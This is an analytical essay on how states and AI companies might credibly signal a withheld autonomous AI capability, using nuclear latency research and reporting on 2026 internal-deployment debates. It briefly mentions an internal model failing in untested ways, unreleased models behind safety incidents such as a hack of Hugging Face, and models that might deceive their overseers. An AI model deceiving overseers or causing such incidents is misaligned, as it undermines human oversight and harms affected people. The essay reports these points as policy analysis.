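# Credibly Signaling an Autonomous AI Capability That Is Held Back

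## What it means to hold back an autonomous AI capability and want rivals to know

An autonomous AI capability is the ability to run AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on the world without a person approving each step. A state or company with this ability may choose not to use it against its competitors, or where they can see it, and still want them to know that it could. Nuclear strategists have for decades studied the similar position of a country that could build a bomb at short notice but hasn't. This became a practical matter for AI in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, had models far more powerful than the ones they sold.

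The holder is the party that has the capability or claims to have it. The rival is the state or company whose beliefs the holder wants to change. A signal is anything the holder does or says to change what the rival believes about a fact the rival cannot observe directly. Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect that acting will leave them worse off.

Autonomy comes in degrees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary on the European Union's AI law, describes a spectrum from small self-contained projects to systems that might one day run very large parts of a company's work. OpenAI's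 model Astra is a current example. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the model can find previously unknown weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended computer systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

OpenAI qualified that description by saying that Astra can do this with the right tools and access. A model alone is not an autonomous system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean both the tools, such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and the code that connects them to the model.

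Fielding a system means putting it into operational use, rather than building, testing or storing it. An actor has a latent capability when it has not fielded a system but could do so within a short, foreseeable time. Conversion time is the time between the decision to field the system and its operational use.

### What the holder may actually have

Some holders keep a finished model inside the organization. Staff have tried it out, and the holder only has to decide whether to use it and then prepare it. How much preparation it needs depends on the use. Pistillo notes that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, was available inside the company for six months before the public could use it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists work that can fill such months: filters against dangerous requests, user interfaces, secure hosting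 with cloud partners, legal and communications work, and extra training for everyday tasks. A holder that wanted to attack a rival's computer networks with the model could skip most of this work, so the usual gap between training and release is probably longer than the conversion time for hostile use.

A holder can have a finished model and still need more work before it would trust the system with an operation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that the company gave to some staff. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access.

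Other holders have only components, such as a capable model without the scaffolding, or good scaffolding without operators who have practiced with it. Their remaining work is to assemble and test the system. Each component also has an ordinary civilian use, so it is hard for a rival to tell a latent weapon from a software business.

The holder furthest from fielding a capability has only the engineers, data and compute to build it. Compute means the chips, data centers and power that developers use to train and run AI models. This holder would need the most time to field the capability, and nobody can be sure that training will produce the ability it has in mind. Outsiders can see the least when a holder is closest to fielding, because a finished model is a set of files, while data centers are large buildings that draw a lot of electricity.

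### Three beliefs

A latent capability influences a rival only if the rival comes to believe three things:

1. The holder has the capability.
2. The holder could field it in time to matter.
3. The holder will not field it unless provoked.

If the rival doubts the first belief, it will treat the claim as a bluff. The second belief depends on how conversion time compares with the length of a crisis, since six months of preparation is little use against an attack that will be over in a week. It also depends on how long the holder's lead will last. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Axios reporter Avery Lotz covered an essay on slowing AI development in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier companies in the United States "are rarely more than a few months apart". While a twenty-year-old bomb design still works,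 a model held back for a year may be fielded only after a rival has one just as good.

The third belief has two halves, since the rival must expect the holder to act if provoked and to refrain otherwise. Some simple arithmetic shows why the second half matters. Suppose the rival would gain G from the act that the holder wants to prevent, and would lose L if the holder fielded its system. Let *a* be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that the holder is able to field the system in time, which covers the first two beliefs. Given that ability, let *r* be the probability of fielding after a provocation and *u* the probability of fielding without one. A rival that weighs expected gains and losses will refrain only if

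a × (r − u) × L > G.

Suppose G = 10, L = 100, a = 0.5 and r = 0.6. If the rival thinks the holder is unlikely to field the system unprovoked, with u = 0.1, the left side is 25 and the rival refrains. If it thinks the holder will probably field the system eventually anyway, with u = 0.5, the left side falls to 5 and the rival goes ahead. Better proof of the capability would not deter the rival in that case, because raising *a* to 0.9 brings the left side only to 9, still below G. A dramatic display may also raise *u* along with *a*, if the rival takes it for preparation. Demonstrations, holdings of compute, test results and deliberate vagueness each change only some of these quantities, and they should be compared by which ones they change.

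### Why a state would want to be believed

Deterrence is the most obvious motive. A state may want an adversary to fear a capable autonomous system without taking on the risks of running one, such as accidents, escalation, or exposing its methods to anyone who captures the traces. The nuclear counterpart is called latent nuclear deterrence. Bargaining is a second motive. A state can offer to leave a capability unfielded in exchange for something, perhaps a matching limit on the other side, but the offer is worthless if the other side doubts the capability exists. The third motive is insurance, where a state wants to be able to field a system quickly if circumstances get worse. Unlike the other two, insurance works even if no rival ever hears of the capability.

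The best-developed proposal for latent AI capability in 2026 was mostly about insurance against losing access to foreign AI. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argued that Europe needs "AI latency", the capacity to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They reasoned that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, citing an estimate of $300 billion and a decade of investment for a fully European set of digital technologies. But if Europe only adopts foreign AI, they argued, it has nothing to fall back on if the supply stops. They took the idea of latency from states such as Japan, which has a large civilian nuclear industry and stocks of separated plutonium but remains formally non-nuclear.

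Rather than wait for all of Europe to agree, they would start with a coalition of willing countries, each bringing a national center of expertise, such as the company Mistral in France. The strategy has five elements:

- a flagship program to adapt leading open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and to distill capable ones, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Singapore's SEA-LION program is the example to copy;
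- shared compute and strategic datasets on the coalition's own soil;
- a pool of talent that covers every stage from data engineering to deployment and safety;
- governments that buy some open-source AI and practice switching between suppliers, so that they can replace a model in a crisis;
- agreed thresholds for activating the whole arrangement, such as sudden export restrictions or the loss of access to a foreign model in critical sectors. The authors want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, the alliance's mutual defense clause.

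In the terms above, this is a holder with the means to build and some components. Ward-Jackson and McBride claim that latency would bring deterrence as well as resilience. They have a point, because a supplier gains less from cutting Europe off if Europe can replace the product within weeks. But they say almost nothing about how the supplier would come to believe that Europe could replace it, or do so that quickly. The proposal is about surviving a shock, and a second-tier model kept for that purpose threatens nobody. The last element of the proposal is probably the most useful for signaling, because thresholds that Europe announced in advance would show a supplier exactly which acts to avoid.

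### Why a company would, and why its threat is different

Companies have more audiences, including investors, recruits and customers. Investors who value a developer for its future models have reason to care about what it has not yet released; Lotz notes that Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Recruits and customers respond to restraint as well as to capability. In the essay, Amodei describes asking new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had won them over. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. An announcement that a company is holding back a very strong model appeals to all these groups. A rival should therefore discount it, because the company would want to make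 it whether or not it was true.

Regulators and competitors can draw opposite lessons from the same facts. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers earn more trust from governments by disclosing how they use and safeguard their internal models than by disclosing nothing. They also warn that news of a large shift of compute to internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research.

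A company's threat to deploy is weaker than a state's. Companies normally make money by deploying, so competitors expect deployment anyway, and *u* in the arithmetic above is high. They therefore learn little from "We will release ours if you release yours." The threatened harm is also commercial, since a company cannot lawfully attack its competitors' networks, whereas a state can field a system as a weapon. The company does not fully control the decision either, because its government may restrict, buy or requisition the model. A foreign state would therefore be sensible to count a private lab's best model, at least in part, as a latent capability of the country where the lab is based.

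### A model that works inside the lab and never leaves it

A lab that never releases a model may not be holding it back if its staff use it all day to write code, run experiments and prepare training data. Under the usual definition, from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, a system is internally deployed when only the developing organization can use it. Charnock and colleagues instead count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks, meaning those that materially shape the developer's own research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. Fielding depends on what a model does rather than on who may use it.

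*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) supports drawing the line there. It separates internal deployment from development, where tools exist but are not yet operational. It notes that an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers and modify production systems, which an external chatbot cannot do. It also notes that companies often use internal versions that comply with any request. A model can therefore have more freedom to act inside the lab than outside it.

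The companies treat internal use as a step that needs its own decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Lotz reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. The law is less settled. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, though it uses the word "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties.

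Internal use already affects the pace of research. METR, an organization that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the main finding, which was that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. That figure covers the company's overall pace, so AI may not account for all of the increase. Still, a competitor that is falling behind because of a rival's unreleased model has little reason to consider that model unused.

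Whether a model counts as fielded should depend on the purpose. The model in this example is fielded for research and latent for everything else, including sale to the public and operations against another state. A lab that says it is holding a model back tells its rivals very little unless it specifies which uses it is holding the model back from.

That ambiguity was part of an argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some people favored reserving future frontier models for internal use. Another idea was to offer outsiders narrower products in fields such as science and enterprise work. Others wanted to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could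 slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills's reporting supports that statement, as it found that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Critics wanted to close the gap between labs' internal and public models by limiting how labs use unreleased ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Brinton calculated from METR's chart that Anthropic's internal models had led its public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September. He proposed that labs use only released models for their own research. Patel proposed that no model help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He expects the gap to widen otherwise,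 because each release takes a leading lab time and uses up political goodwill, while being first to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, would bring in far more long-term revenue. He also argues that a lab must solve any problem that would prevent a public release before it can trust a model to build another. This argument is persuasive for models that might deceive their overseers, but less so for misuse, because a lab can vet its staff but not the public.

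The reason for holding back also affects what rivals will believe. If a company withholds a model because it cannot control it, competitors have reason to doubt that the company could deploy it in time, or at all. And if safety is the real obstacle, the company will release the model once its engineers solve the problem, whatever its rivals have done.

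## What states gained from being able to build nuclear weapons

On March 11, 1977, General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, announced that his country's research and industry could largely meet the needs of its armed forces. He warned that if anyone attacked, Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons and a third world war would follow. He said that whether it had to start making a bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". By 1966 the country had reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium at a research institute outside Belgrade, but it never built a bomb.

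The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann opens *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the theory chapter of his book, with this warning. He writes that other countries, including Argentina, Iran, Germany, Spain and Taiwan, have used their bomb-making potential in a similar way. Their record is the obvious place to look for evidence on whether a withheld AI capability could influence a rival.

The Yugoslav case also shows how hard that record is to interpret. Nobody attacked Yugoslavia, but perhaps nobody had planned to. It is also unclear how much capability Yugoslavia had to back its threat. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) note in *Almost nuclear* that it could produce only small, laboratory-scale amounts of plutonium, so some analysts might not count it as a latent nuclear power.

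### Three kinds of threat

Fuhrmann distinguishes three ways in which a country without a bomb can deter with one:

- In deterrence by proliferation, the holder threatens to acquire the weapon but not necessarily to use it. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, did this in 1961 when he declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. A new nuclear power limits what its rivals can do militarily, adds to the risk of accidents and embarrasses the leaders who provoked it.
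- In deterrence by delayed attack, the holder threatens to build a bomb after a war has begun and then use it. Even nuclear powers tend to consider the bomb late in a war, which gives a latent one time to catch up.
- In deterrence by doubt, the rival cannot tell whether the holder already has a bomb, as American commanders could not with Iraq in 1991.

A threat to acquire the bomb is easier to believe than a threat to drop it, because the state making the threat has less to lose by carrying it out. But acquiring the bomb would hurt the rival far less than a nuclear attack would. The threat also depends heavily on assurance, because a rival that expects the state to build the bomb anyway loses little by attacking.

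Japan has ratified the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and it lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants. No credible analyst thinks it has a bomb. In 1999, however, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could make a crude one within a year, and other estimates range from under six months to two years. *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) quotes a Japanese defense official who expected Japan to begin the process of building nuclear weapons if a North Korean missile hit its soil, even one without a nuclear warhead. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) recounts how Joe Biden, as vice president, pressed Xi Jinping, China's leader, to restrain North Korea by warning him that Japan could otherwise arm itself "virtually overnight".

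States that could build nuclear weapons have also used that ability to put pressure on allies. In 1973 the Spanish government gave Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, a study indicating that Spain could build a bomb quickly, hoping the United States would do more to protect Spain. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, doubt that latency does much to deter enemies, but they accept that it can help a country bargain with an ally. Their example is West Germany, which bargained hard with the United States over what it would get for forgoing nuclear weapons. This only works on an ally that dislikes proliferation. Donald Trump has in the past endorsed a Japanese bomb, and Fuhrmann points out that if that became American policy, Japan's threat to build one would no longer put pressure on the United States.

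Officials in these countries often believed that the strategy worked. A secret Brazilian document from 1978 said that latency increased the country's bargaining power, and a former Japanese defense minister, Satoshi Morimoto, spoke of its "very great defensive deterrent functions". These beliefs are limited evidence, because officials who have spent heavily on a nuclear program have reason to think well of it, and deterrence depends on what the rival thinks.

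### Why delay weakens the threat

A country with a nuclear arsenal can retaliate at once, while a country that is only able to build nuclear weapons has to build one first. Fuhrmann sees several problems with this delay. The rival's leaders may not think far enough ahead to see the danger. If they do, they may expect to avoid it by winning quickly, bombing the country's nuclear plants, or using sanctions and aid to stop the program. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in little more than a month in 1939, and probably no country without nuclear weapons today could assemble one that fast. Leaders may also give less weight to a later harm than to an immediate one, especially if they expect to be out of office when it arrives.

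A rough calculation shows how these problems add up. Suppose the rival sees a 0.5 chance that the holder would carry out its threat and a 0.4 chance that the capability would survive long enough. Suppose also that the rival discounts future harm by 10% a month and that the punishment would take three months. It then weighs

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.146,

or about 15% of the full harm. In the earlier arithmetic, 0.5 is *r*, 0.4 is *a*, and the discount reduces L. If the full harm is 100 and the rival has no fear of unprovoked fielding, the threat deters only acts worth less than about 15 to the rival.

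In this example, the chance of survival affects the figure more than the discount does. Removing the discount would raise the figure only from 15% to 20%, whereas raising the chance of survival from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise it to 29%. A shorter conversion time helps mainly because it leaves the rival less time to interfere. The discount is also steep, since 10% a month compounds to 72% over a year. That may be realistic for a leader who fears only that a neighbor will acquire a bomb, but it is much less realistic for one who expects a nuclear strike, which Fuhrmann says would still be horrific after a delay of eighteen months.

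Carrying out the threat also hurts the state that makes it. Building a bomb takes a lot of money and can bring sanctions and strain relations with important partners. It is also hard to undo, as South Africa is the only country that has fully dismantled nuclear bombs it built itself. Rivals will therefore doubt the threat when little is at stake. For example, when Russian military planes briefly violated Japanese airspace in January 2006, Japan scrambled fighters, but nobody would have expected it to build a bomb over the incident.

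The other big problem is instability, because a latent capability may provoke the attack its holder wants to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which countries seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. A rival may also use force to settle an unrelated dispute before the balance of power shifts, or start building a bomb of its own.

### The conditions for success

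Fuhrmann argues that a latent state can reduce these problems if it has the right technology, the stakes are high, and others believe it is restrained.

The technology he means is a plant that enriches uranium or reprocesses spent reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium. Either can supply fissile material, the explosive core of a bomb. The state would still have to turn the material into a weapon and fit it to a missile or aircraft, but obtaining the material is by far the hardest step. Countries have taken about six years on average to show that they could make it and ten to produce significant quantities. Of the 18 countries that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded.

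A working plant therefore shortens the conversion time by years. A program that has reached this stage is also harder to destroy, because the country usually has facilities in many places, may have secret ones, and has engineers who can rebuild what an enemy bombs.

The plant also makes foreign governments think about the bomb. Fuhrmann compares Argentina with Belgium in the early 1980s. Both could have built a weapon in about the same time, and Belgium might have finished first. But Argentina had an active program to produce fissile material, while Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974. Other governments worried about an Argentine bomb, but Fuhrmann finds no sign that the possibility of a Belgian one affected anyone's calculations. Rivals may therefore not take a capability into account even when it is real and fairly well known.

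A threat to build nuclear weapons is believable when the stakes are high. A government might well accept sanctions and isolation to get a bomb after an invasion, but not after a minor border incident.

Restraint means convincing others that the holder won't build the bomb unless someone attacks or threatens it. A state can do this by joining the NPT, complying with it, and avoiding work that has no civilian use, such as designing nuclear explosives or preparing a test site. This makes a preventive attack less urgent and gives the rival something to lose by misbehaving. But it also undermines deterrence by doubt, because a rival that believes in the holder's restraint won't suspect it of hiding a bomb.

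Political scientists disagree about whether a state can be too close to a bomb. Tristan Volpe argues that a state on the verge of a weapon struggles to reassure others that it will stop there, and so loses influence. Fuhrmann thinks being closer is better for deterrence but agrees that reassurance is essential. They disagree partly because Volpe focuses on using latency to extract concessions, while Fuhrmann focuses mostly on using it to prevent attacks.

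In April 2025 Fuhrmann judged that Iran was well placed technologically but handicapped because some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build a bomb. That June, Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), Fuhrmann kept the same three conditions and still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan particularly well positioned. All three can make fissile material, and few if any foreign observers believe that they are racing to build a weapon.

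### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann and Tkach made the first systematic attempt to measure these effects. They identified 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012 in 31 countries, ten of which went on to acquire nuclear weapons. For each pair of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000, they checked whether one had started a militarized dispute with the other, which includes threats and shows of force as well as fighting. With other factors held at their averages, a target with latent nuclear capability was nearly 40% less likely to face a dispute. The result held after they accounted for active weapons programs. They called it preliminary and warned that it was only a correlation.

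In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Mehta and Whitlark came to the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Using a different design, they looked at violent disputes and found no significant link between having latency and being a target. However, they found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions.

The two pairs of researchers disagree partly because they counted different things. Latency might discourage threats and displays of force without affecting the rarer cases in which a state has already decided to fight. Both studies also have a selection problem. Whitlark and Mehta found that rivalries and alliances help explain which countries seek latency. A country with dangerous rivals would face more disputes whatever technology it had, which could hide a real deterrent effect. But some latent states, such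 as the Netherlands, are rich and have powerful allies, which could make latency seem to deter disputes even if it doesn't.

Fuhrmann has since offered another explanation. The earlier studies, including his own, treated latency as having the same effect everywhere. If latency helps restrained states and hurts states racing for a bomb, the average effect will depend on which countries and years are in the data.

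Fuhrmann tested this on pairs of rivals between 1946 and 2010. For each pair, he measured how similarly the two countries voted at the United Nations, a standard indicator of how far their foreign policies agree. Using matching and difference-in-differences, he compared the change after one rival became latent with the change over the same period in similar pairs where neither did. He reports that agreement rose by 8% to 12% when the newly latent state had a restrained program, an effect that lasted at least six years. When the state was racing for a bomb, agreement fell by 10% to 32%.

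In *Reaping Rewards* (2024), Fuhrmann extended the analysis to fatal military disputes, international crises and deployments of American troops. States that could build nuclear weapons but held back had fewer crises, and those allied with the United States eventually hosted more American troops. Their rivals were also less likely to build nuclear weapons. For states racing to build them, deterrence was much less reliable, and the risks of preventive attack and arms races were significant.

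This is the best evidence so far that latency can bring political benefits, though Fuhrmann expects them to be small and inconsistent. It also explains the earlier contradiction. But it is weaker evidence about signaling, because a change in UN votes is very different from a decision not to attack. Fuhrmann also classified programs in hindsight, counting one as unrestrained if the leadership had decided to build the bomb, had made it a national priority and did not intend to turn back. A rival at the time could not have seen any of that directly. It would also have had reason to be suspicious, since according to Whitlark and Mehta, 27 of the 32 countries that ever had latency had a weapons program at some point.

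### The skeptics

Much of the criticism of latent deterrence grew out of an argument about disarmament. In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. He argued that nobody would start a major war because everyone would know it would end in rearmament and nuclear attack. Michael Mazarr and others later developed the idea under the name "virtual nuclear arsenals".

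The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought a world in which states had given up nuclear weapons but could rebuild them would be dangerous. In a crisis, each state would rush to rearm before its rivals, because the first to finish would briefly be superior. The strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor". Michael Quinlan, a former official in the British Ministry of Defence, objected that it assumed "a world-wide and long-sighted wisdom" in governments that it would be imprudent to count on.

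Fuhrmann replies that a latent deterrent may be worse than an arsenal and still be worth having. In a world where some countries have nuclear weapons, the practical alternative to latency for Japan and Germany has been no nuclear deterrent of their own. He answers Quinlan by pointing to enrichment and reprocessing plants, which force other governments to consider the bomb, and the contrast between Argentina and Belgium supports him. He answers Waltz by arguing that restraint reduces the pressure to race. This is less convincing, because Waltz was worried about crises, when a promise of restraint is hardest to believe. Fuhrmann's data cannot settle the matter either. He acknowledges that claims about a world in which every nuclear power has disarmed are close to impossible to test, since no such world has existed.

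### How much of this applies to AI

Fissile material is central to the theory because it is scarce and countable. A bomb needs a certain amount of it, so an analyst who knows what a country's plants can produce can estimate how many bombs it could make and how soon. Compute is the closest counterpart in AI, since it is physical and expensive, and a developer without enough of it cannot train a leading model. But nobody can work out from a count of chips how many weapons a developer could make, because the same data center could be used to train a system for attacking power grids or to answer customers' questions. Compute is also less of a constraint once training is over, because the holder can copy the finished model at almost no cost, while each additional bomb requires more fissile material.

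AI has no counterpart yet to international nuclear inspection, in which an outside body has the right to visit plants and account for material. But nuclear rivals also had to live with a good deal of uncertainty. According to Fuhrmann and Tkach, 21 of the 31 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants built at least one in secret, and only about half of all such plants were under international safeguards at the end of 2012. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* describes how secret foreign help sped up several weapons programs, including through the network of the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. It also argues that almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it really wanted to. Still, nuclear rivals were looking for buildings and materials that took years to produce, while a rival looking for a withheld AI model has to find files.

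The difference in end points is more serious. Since 1945 everyone has known that a nuclear bomb works and roughly what it does to a city. A rival threatened with one may doubt that the holder can build it or would use it, but not that it would do great harm. There is no comparable threshold at which an AI system becomes a weapon, and the damage it could do depends on defenses that the rival can improve. The rival may therefore accept that the holder has a powerful model and still expect little harm from it. This weakens deterrence by delayed attack most, because that threat only works if the harm is large enough to frighten the rival even after the rival has discounted it.

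The missing threshold also makes restraint hard to show. A nuclear holder can stop short of work on explosives, which has no civilian purpose. An AI developer keeps improving its general models for commercial reasons, and each improvement may bring it closer to a hostile use. The closest AI equivalent to weapons-only work is probably preparation against a particular target, such as training operators to break into a rival's networks, but the rival would have trouble seeing whether the holder had refrained from it.

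Nuclear breakout hurts a state partly because it violates a strong norm backed by treaties and the threat of sanctions. Fielding most AI systems, by contrast, is normal and often profitable. This solves one problem of latent deterrence, because a threat to field such a system is easy to believe. But the threat then has the same weakness as a company's threat to deploy, because rivals expect deployment anyway.

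A holder with a finished AI model and practiced operators might need only days or weeks to field it, compared with months for a bomb. The holder can also keep copies in several places, which improves the chance that the capability survives an attack, provided that enough compute survives to run them. But data centers lack the protection that nuclear plants get from the risk that bombing them could spread radioactive material. Fuhrmann observes that, because of this risk, preventive attacks tend to come before a nuclear plant starts operating.

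The last difference is that several of the latent states that did best in Fuhrmann's account, such as Japan and Germany, were already under American protection. The strategy added to the deterrence that the United States provided. Two leading AI powers that each held back a system from use against the other would have no such protector. They would be closer to the situation that worried Waltz, in which each side fears that the other will move first.

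## What makes a claim of capability believable

Outsiders can see little of a withheld AI model, so rivals often have to start from the holder's own claims. But a claim alone gives rivals no reason to believe it if a government without a working system would also gain from making it.

Game theorists call a claim of capability cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by making it and the rival cannot check it. If one wording impressed the rival more than any other, every sender would use it, whatever capability it really had, and the rival would learn to ignore it.

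Cheap talk can be more precise when the parties' interests are closer, a result that *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) credits to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A holder and its rival both want to avoid a war that starts from a misunderstanding, and a weak state that exaggerates may provoke an attack it can't answer. Where that danger is large, a rival can give some weight even to a bare claim, but a holder that only wants to look as strong as possible has no reason to be accurate.

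A reputation for accuracy can also help make a claim believable. Spence observes in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that people who expect to return to a market may report truthfully now so that others believe them later. AI companies have this incentive when they describe the models they sell, because customers soon find out whether a new model is as good as the company said. Customers can't test a model that is never released, so a company lacks this incentive when it describes one.

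### Costs that a bluffer would not pay

Spence was mainly interested in people without such a reputation, like job applicants. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make workers more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs the less productive ones *y*, in money and effort, and the more productive ones only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will skip the education if 2 − *y\** < 1, and the more productive ones will get it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that the educated workers are the more productive ones.

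The same reasoning gives a test for any signal of capability. It separates the capable holder from the bluffer when

cost to the capable holder < benefit of being believed < cost to the bluffer.

If sending a signal brings a benefit of 10, but a capable holder must give up 4 to send it and a bluffer must give up 14, the capable holder gains 6 and the bluffer loses 4. Only the capable holder sends it, so the rival can believe it. If both had to give up 4, both would gain 6 and send the signal, and if both had to give up 14, neither would. The rival would learn nothing in either case, so a signal can require a large sacrifice without proving capability.

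A signal that works in quiet times may fail in a crisis. If the benefit of being believed rises from 10 to 20, a bluff that costs 14 becomes worthwhile. The bluffer's cost can also fall. Frontier companies are only months apart, so a feat that would have cost a weaker developer 14 in the spring may cost it 8 by the fall, and the leader then needs a harder one.

Most real signals separate the two imperfectly, because bluffers differ in what they can afford. Suppose a rival starts with a 30% belief that the holder is capable. Every capable holder would send a certain signal, and so would a quarter of bluffers. On seeing it, the rival should raise its belief to

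0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.63.

That is a large change, and it may be enough to deter even though the rival is far from certain.

### Four kinds of cost

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, brought this theory to relations between states and distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, so that they will suffer later if they back down, or they can sink costs by spending money now. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by asking when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on carrying out the threat. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI:

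- **Tied hands:** the sender pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may lose support at home. The AI examples include public commitments to test models and votes in international bodies.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender pays now and never gets the money back, whatever it does next. The AI examples include large investments in facilities for testing models.
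- **Installment costs:** the sender commits to paying in the future, whatever happens. Quek's example is the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. In AI, the sender might keep up a system for verifying what its models do or for accounting for how data centers use their chips.
- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays now but recovers some of the cost if it follows through. A state that builds bomb shelters has made a later war less costly for itself. The AI examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily.

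Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory and that the threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
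|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs helped when they were small; a small cost of any other kind was no better than none. Quek suggests that a weak signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to pay for a stronger one, and concludes that reducible costs work differently from the rest.

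That conclusion needs some caution because the wording probably affected the ratings a good deal. All four experiments included a threat that cost nothing, yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is bigger than the gain from a high cost for every kind except reducible costs. Reducible costs also started from the lowest rating, and at the high level they did no better than tied hands.

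Other evidence is mixed too. In an earlier game experiment by Quek, senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but receivers were just as likely to give way without the signal as with it. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that both of Fearon's kinds of signal affected how members of Israel's parliament judged resolve. All these experiments told people what the signal cost, or at least that it was costly, whereas a rival watching an AI developer would have to guess.

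Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing troops sinks costs and also ties hands by improving the chance of winning a war. In his model this makes bluffing possible, which it was not in models with only one kind of cost. A state that sets aside compute and trains operators for an AI system would likewise spend money and make the system easier to field.

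### Why most of the theory is about intentions

Fearon and Quek studied how a state can show that it is willing to fight. The AI examples in *Decoding Intentions* are mostly about how a government or company can show that it means to act responsibly. Signals of intent like these can be informative even when they cost every sender the same. A government that cares deeply about a disputed island will spend more to keep others away than one that barely cares, so others can infer from its spending how much it cares.

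This doesn't work as well for capability. An actor without a working system wants rivals to believe it has one at least as much as an actor that does, and perhaps more, because the bluffer has nothing to fall back on. The two will differ in what they are willing to sacrifice to send a signal only if having the capability reduces the sacrifice required.

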